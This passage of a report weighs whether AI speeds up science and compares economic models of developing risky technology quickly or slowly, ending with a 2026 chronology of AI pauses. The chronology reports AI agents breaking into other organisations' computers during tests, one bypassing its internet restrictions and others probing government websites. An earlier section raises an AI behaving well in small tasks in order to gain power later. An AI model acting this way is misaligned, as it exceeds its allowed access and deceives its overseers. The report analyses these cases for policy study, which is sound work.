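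Two results from 24 November might have more practical value. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI published faster methods for multiplying matrices, which is much of what AI systems do, and for the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to process signals. For a signal with *n* data points, the number of steps in the Fourier transform would grow in proportion to *n*√(log *n*) instead of *n* log *n*. With a million points, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps, other things being equal. But other things often differ, and a method that needs fewer steps for huge problems may have such large overheads that it is slower for any problem people actually have.

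The proofs could also have less scientific value if nobody understands them. Alpöge said he had a draft of more than 250,000 pages and admitted he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). On Mokyr's account, progress continues when people know why something works, and they can't learn this from a certificate that a statement is true. But a result can be useful before anyone understands it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his work, although he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

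### AI in the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, a kind of discovery that biologists can't check by running a program. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme. The pattern resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's main gene-editing tools. Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks or months to do such a search.

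Nobody has shown what the system does, or that it can edit genes. The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their findings, and had shared key results with Claude while using it for work. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those results. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. But even if Claude found the pattern independently, people had found it first, so AI only added speed.

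Anthropic's work on binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target as many drugs do, is better evidence because other companies tested the results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, with rates ranging from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Anthropic estimates that 10 to 15% is typical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Designing a binder from scratch has usually taken months per target. Making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, however quickly AI designs them.

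This matters for Amodei's prediction, which requires biology to go about ten times faster. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two of them spent on design and analysis. Even if AI did that part instantly, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the work that AI can't speed up must take no more than one year of the original ten.

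Amodei anticipated this objection. He lists slow experiments among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, but argues that clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it, and regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year. He may be right, but faster trials would then depend on AI producing much better drugs, and designing a protein that sticks to its target is only an early step towards a working drug.

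### AI that does AI research

AI could speed up every other field if it first sped up its own development. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by giving agents research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both resulting pieces of work. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, though they suggest that good engineering isn't enough for good research.

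Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, even though AI now writes most of its code. The formula above helps explain how both can be true. If programming took 40% of the company's research time and AI made it ten times as fast, research as a whole would be about 1.6 times as fast. An increase smaller than a doubling would still be very valuable and could accumulate over several years.

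The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence that AI can make discoveries, but there is still only weak evidence that it makes science as a whole much faster. Even a good medicine has to be manufactured and tested in patients, which takes much longer than the day a computer may need to check a proof.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think Amodei and Garrett both expect too much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factories gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work.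 They expect the last step to be slow, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

They also doubt that people will lose control of AI. They argue that a company won't give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at ordinary tasks first. They want governments to strengthen general defences, such as computer security, and oppose attempts to stop the spread of powerful AI.

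The October manuscripts and the Riemann proof don't refute this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods can improve quickly. The slow growth in American firms' use of AI fits their expectations. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In the 2026 forecasting tournament, the best AI systems almost matched the professionals, so the prediction had not yet failed, but it looked much less likely to hold than it had in 2025.

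OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any customer had used them. Slow adoption can't prevent harm that begins in the developer's laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure, and that they already recommend better security. Their argument is weakest against an AI system that behaves well in small tasks because it expects to gain more power that way, since we could then learn little from its good record. They think researchers should study this problem, but that it shouldn't determine policy.

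### Benefits nobody predicted

Forecasters can be wrong about benefits too. When the first laser worked in 1960, one of the people who helped build it called it a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now carry most of the world's internet traffic and correct people's eyesight. Even records made afterwards can miss a benefit. Nordhaus found that official price statistics missed most of the fall in the price of light because they tracked what people paid for candles, oil and electricity, not what they paid for the light itself.

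The people who decide what to invent may also have little reason to count such benefits. In a 2004 study, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Consumers received most of the rest. This is divided interest in reverse, since a company might abandon an invention that would greatly benefit society because the company would earn too little from it. Developers of a dangerous technology also bear only a small part of the harm, so we can't tell from companies' choices whether they are building too much or too little.

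Under this report's definition, an unexpected benefit is a miscalculation if decision-makers regularly plan for less than they get. The optimists could therefore be right about progress even if forecasts remain poor. Deutsch's view practically requires poor forecasts, because nobody can plan for knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Garrett's claim that every technical civilisation significantly misjudges AI would be true even if AI had turned out far better than expected in all of them.

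## Is it safer to develop an uncertain technology slowly or quickly?

Deutsch wants societies to advance quickly so that they can cope with dangers nobody foresaw, while people who call for a pause want time to find the dangers first. Economists have modelled both ideas and reached opposite conclusions, largely because some assume that existing technology is safe and others assume that it could destroy us.

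### Waiting for bad news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after finding that they harm pupils' learning.

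Society learns about the danger by waiting. Let μ be the probability we currently give to the technology being disastrous, and λ the rate at which the disaster would strike if it is. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose μ starts at 10% and λ is 5% a year. Out of 100 such technologies, 10 are disastrous, and about 3.7 of those would still look fine after 20 years. The other 90 would look fine too, so the chance that an apparently safe technology is disastrous would have fallen to 3.7 out of 93.7, or about 4%.

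An industry should switch when its gain this year is greater than its expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year (μ × λ), times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the total loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. If half of industries would be stuck, the two chances multiply to 0.25% at the start and about 0.1% after 20 years, so the gain needed to justify switching shrinks as time passes without a disaster.

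It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually. Industries where a disaster would do little harm should adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence in it grows. If every industry switched at once and the disaster then struck, half of them would be unable to switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. In their example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and the chance that the new one is disastrous starts at 20%. The table shows when industries should switch according to their formula.

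| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First industry switches | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Half have switched | After 35 years | After 48 years |
| All have switched | After 43 years | After 59 years |

A technology that improves faster overtakes the old one sooner, so the safest industries adopt it earlier. But riskier industries wait longer, because the model assumes that harm grows in proportion to what the technology can do. If we discount the future at 4% a year, a harm that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year for ever is equivalent to losing about $71 today, or $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow, but a few years' delay removes only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation or something else prevented people from misusing the technology.

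In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm, even though every company forecasts perfectly. This is divided interest. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation while democracy suffers. A government could tax each industry's use of the technology by the amount of expected harm the industry ignores, but it would need to know a great deal about every industry. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous uses until a set date.

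### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that many harms appear only through use, so waiting would teach us nothing about them. Collingridge's dilemma starts from the same observation.

A small version of his model shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 3 in each. Using it everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. By the second period, we know whether it is harmful. If we can withdraw it, we keep it only if it is harmless, which adds 0.6 on average. The total is 0.4, so we should go ahead even though we expect to lose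 at first. If we can't withdraw it, we expect to lose another 0.2, so we should not start using it.

In this example, if the chance of harm is 35% and we can't withdraw the technology, the best plan is to introduce it in slightly under half of its possible uses and expand only if no harm appears.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses, where governments can respond to what they learn. His argument for speed doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves nobody to respond.

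In practice, we learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both and concludes that the safest policy is a limit on how fast developers may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer may go slower than the limit, for example because it has discovered something worrying that the regulator doesn't know. No other policy does better in the worst case, whatever the developer privately learns. The limit protects society from a reckless developer, but the regulator sets it using its own estimate of the danger, so it doesn't protect society if the regulator has misjudged the technology.

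### When standing still is dangerous

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes that the world is already dangerous. Existing technology creates state risk, which builds up the longer a civilisation stays at a given level of technology, just as a hiker faces more danger the longer she takes to cross a slope where rocks fall.

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.2% a year, and we need 100 years to develop technology that removes it. The chance of surviving those years is exp(−0.002 × 100), or about 82%. If we develop the technology in half the time, the chance is about 90%. If progress stops permanently and we never develop it, the chance of survival drops below half after about 350 years and keeps falling towards zero.

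Faster development helps here only because the technology it leads to is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect this because richer societies buy more safety. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first did, but someone with a comfortable life has more to lose by dying. As people's incomes rise, they become willing to give up a larger share to avoid disaster. Risk could then rise while societies are poor and fall once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality.

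In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This benefit is small, and a single badly misjudged technology could easily cancel it.

The long-run result also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, a catastrophe eventually happens in this model, even under the best policy. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

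### Danger from each new step

The hiker might also trip because she is hurrying. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, not from time spent at the old one. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk", and credits Ord with the term "transition risk".

If progress requires ten steps and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, whether they take a year or a century. But if moving twice as fast doubles the risk of each step, because developers skip tests or have less time to learn from the previous one, the chance of survival falls to about 82%.

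Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) belongs to the first kind, where society's main choice is when to stop. In his leading example, AI makes people 10% richer each year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in return for becoming about 55 times richer. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%. Planners who agree about the danger can therefore accept very different levels of risk because they value extra income differently.

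Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, accepts more risk because he considers only people who are already alive. They will die anyway without much better medicine, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In many of his examples, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, since those generations are not yet facing death and could lose everything if superintelligence went wrong.

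Most technological progress probably involves both kinds of risk. Suppose that at normal speed we need a century to get through a dangerous period, with a state risk of 0.2% a year, and that the steps along the way add about a 10% risk in total. Also suppose that moving faster makes each step more dangerous in proportion. If we move at *v* times normal speed, the chance of survival is

exp(−0.2/*v* − 0.1*v*)

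| Speed | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- |
| Half of normal | 64% |
| Normal | 74% |
| Twice normal | 74% |
| Four times normal | 64% |

The best speed is about 1.4 times normal, which gives 75%. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also think good policy can make speed less dangerous, because one safety measure may protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage, for example, can help detect a new disease whichever laboratory it escapes from. But each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment, and they admit that their model gives too much weight to measures that cover many experiments. AI safety work includes both kinds of measure. A method for finding hidden goals might work on many AI systems, but someone still has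 to test each new system.

The business newsletter 2PM took Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised paper as a general case against slowing down. 2PM's founder writes in *Strategy* (2026) that if danger already exists, slower progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a narrower conclusion. In the 2024 version, they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, because faster growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that their paper doesn't support the view, possibly held by Andreessen, that safety should never require much sacrifice.

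The two conclusions are compatible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance when the present is dangerous, while Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast to adopt one risky technology when the old one is safe. A government could therefore sensibly want faster progress in general and slower adoption of AI.

### If the planner is wrong

The planners in these models know the size of each risk, or at least hold reasonable beliefs about it, but Garrett claims that real planners do neither.

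Knowing that we have underestimated the danger doesn't tell us whether to slow down unless we also know which danger we have underestimated. In the example above, suppose that a planner chooses 1.4 times normal speed. If the transition risk is really ten times as high as the planner thinks, the chance of survival is 21%. The best achievable chance is 41%, at a little under half of normal speed. If the state risk is ten times as high instead, the two percentages are the same, but the best speed is more than four times normal.

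A planner can also misjudge how soon a problem would appear. We saw that 20 years without a disaster lowers a 10% suspicion that a technology is disastrous to about 4%, if such a technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. If the true chance is 0.5% a year, the suspicion should fall only to about 9%. CFCs, for example, damaged the ozone layer, but nothing alarmed anyone for over 40 years.

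The argument that richer societies buy more safety has a similar weakness. People won't pay to prevent a danger they haven't noticed or that mostly affects someone else. The United States became much richer during the half-century before it started removing lead from petrol. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at their own pace however fast technology advances, and accelerating technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Laws and treaties may also develop at their own pace, since faster computers don't make diplomats reach agreement sooner. Using a related model of AI, Growiec (2025) also concludes in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society needs stronger safeguards.

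#### If no warning comes first

We may learn little about a much stronger AI system from years of safe experience with weak ones. If the first sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, waiting helps only if people use the time to investigate or reduce the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much time they might need. He uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in which companies go from an AI that fully automates programming to one that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The government promises to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month. It also promises to delay development by no more than 12 months, because a rival would otherwise catch up.

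Without better protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes about three months if a company puts all its computing power into safety, or 17 months for all of them. The company has 30 months, so it can just about manage. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

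Gan's preferred plan is to do the safety research first and then follow the normal path of development. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait it could run its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose about 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

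These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. Another paper that uses them, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats 75% as the top of a range and also considers 25%. More importantly, as Gan says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A long delay achieves little if each month of research barely reduces it.

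The effect of a pause also depends on what a company does during it. If it stops developing new systems and keeps selling the old ones, it temporarily avoids transition risk but not state risk. If it slows down without doing more safety research, then in Gan's model it faces the same transition risk spread over more months, plus extra state risk.

#### If rivals don't stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two companies whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances.

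Each company weighs how much another step would raise its profits against the chance that the step would destroy everything. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 2% but carry a 1% chance of disaster, the company would carry on. If the work would raise profits by 1% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, it would rather stop, provided that its rival stopped too.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the gain, because whichever stops first knows that its rival will notice and no longer have a reason to continue. But if each learns of a stop only after a long delay, neither can count on the other to respond in time. They can then keep racing until disaster strikes, each continuing only because it expects the other to.

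Two companies will also race until disaster strikes if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With more trust, they might stop or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because it tempts each company to wait until it sees the other stop. Very fast detection removes this problem.

The companies in this model can fail to stop even though they understand the danger perfectly. When they do stop, they choose the point that suits their profits, which may be far beyond the point that suits everyone else. Inspectors who can confirm that a company has stopped would help with the first problem. To solve the second, someone other than the companies would have to set the limit.

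### Slowing only the dangerous parts

In 2002, Bostrom suggested an intermediate policy called differential technological development. It involves delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

Suppose it becomes easy to design deadly viruses in 2035, and in 2045 we get vaccines that protect against nearly all of them. If the risk in between is 1% a year, the ten-year gap carries a total risk of about 10%. Bringing both technologies forward by five years would leave the gap unchanged. Bringing the vaccines forward by five years and delaying the virus tools by three would shrink the gap to two years and the risk to about 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

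*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's objection that invention and development are hardly separable from the science behind them. But the article argues that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is close. A policy that works for only a few years would be a poor defence against a permanent danger, but it could be enough to get through a short and unusually risky transition.

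For AI, governments could apply the idea to computing power. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5% for safety. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require at least 25% for published safety research and 70% for customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Regulators would have to check how companies classified their work, since a company could label almost anything that makes AI more reliable as safety research. The policy also depends on correctly judging which research is protective, so it reduces the need for an accurate forecast but doesn't remove it.

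### What happened in 2026

According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to Gan, Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could give safety researchers another year or two, and that today's AI systems make their research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

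Neither company promised to stop on its own. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests why a company might not pause if it doubts that its rivals would stop too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

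On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Within days the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

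The US government refused to slow development. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which might help each learn of the other's accidents but doesn't commit either to stopping development.

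The pauses are some evidence that developers can learn in time. The incidents were serious enough to reveal a problem but mild enough for people to correct it, as in Gans's account of learning by use. But OpenAI's agent got round its restrictions only 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run, so the first pause had not solved the general problem of containing agents.

We can't tell whether the pauses made a catastrophe less likely, because we don't know what would have happened without them. They were probably too short to do much by themselves. In Gan's scenario, devoting all of a company's computing power to safety for two weeks would reduce the danger of later systems by only about 10%, and neither company said it had done this.

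One company's pause also didn't stop the others. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. In October and November, OpenAI and Anthropic published the mathematical results described earlier. These results show how much people can still do with existing systems while training is on hold, so a pause in training leaves state risk in place. They don't show whether OpenAI had resumed training, since it could have used a model it had already trained.

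Most of these decisions followed incidents, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would stop because of a forecast alone, especially with a rival close behind. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of internal test results, before the public had used it.
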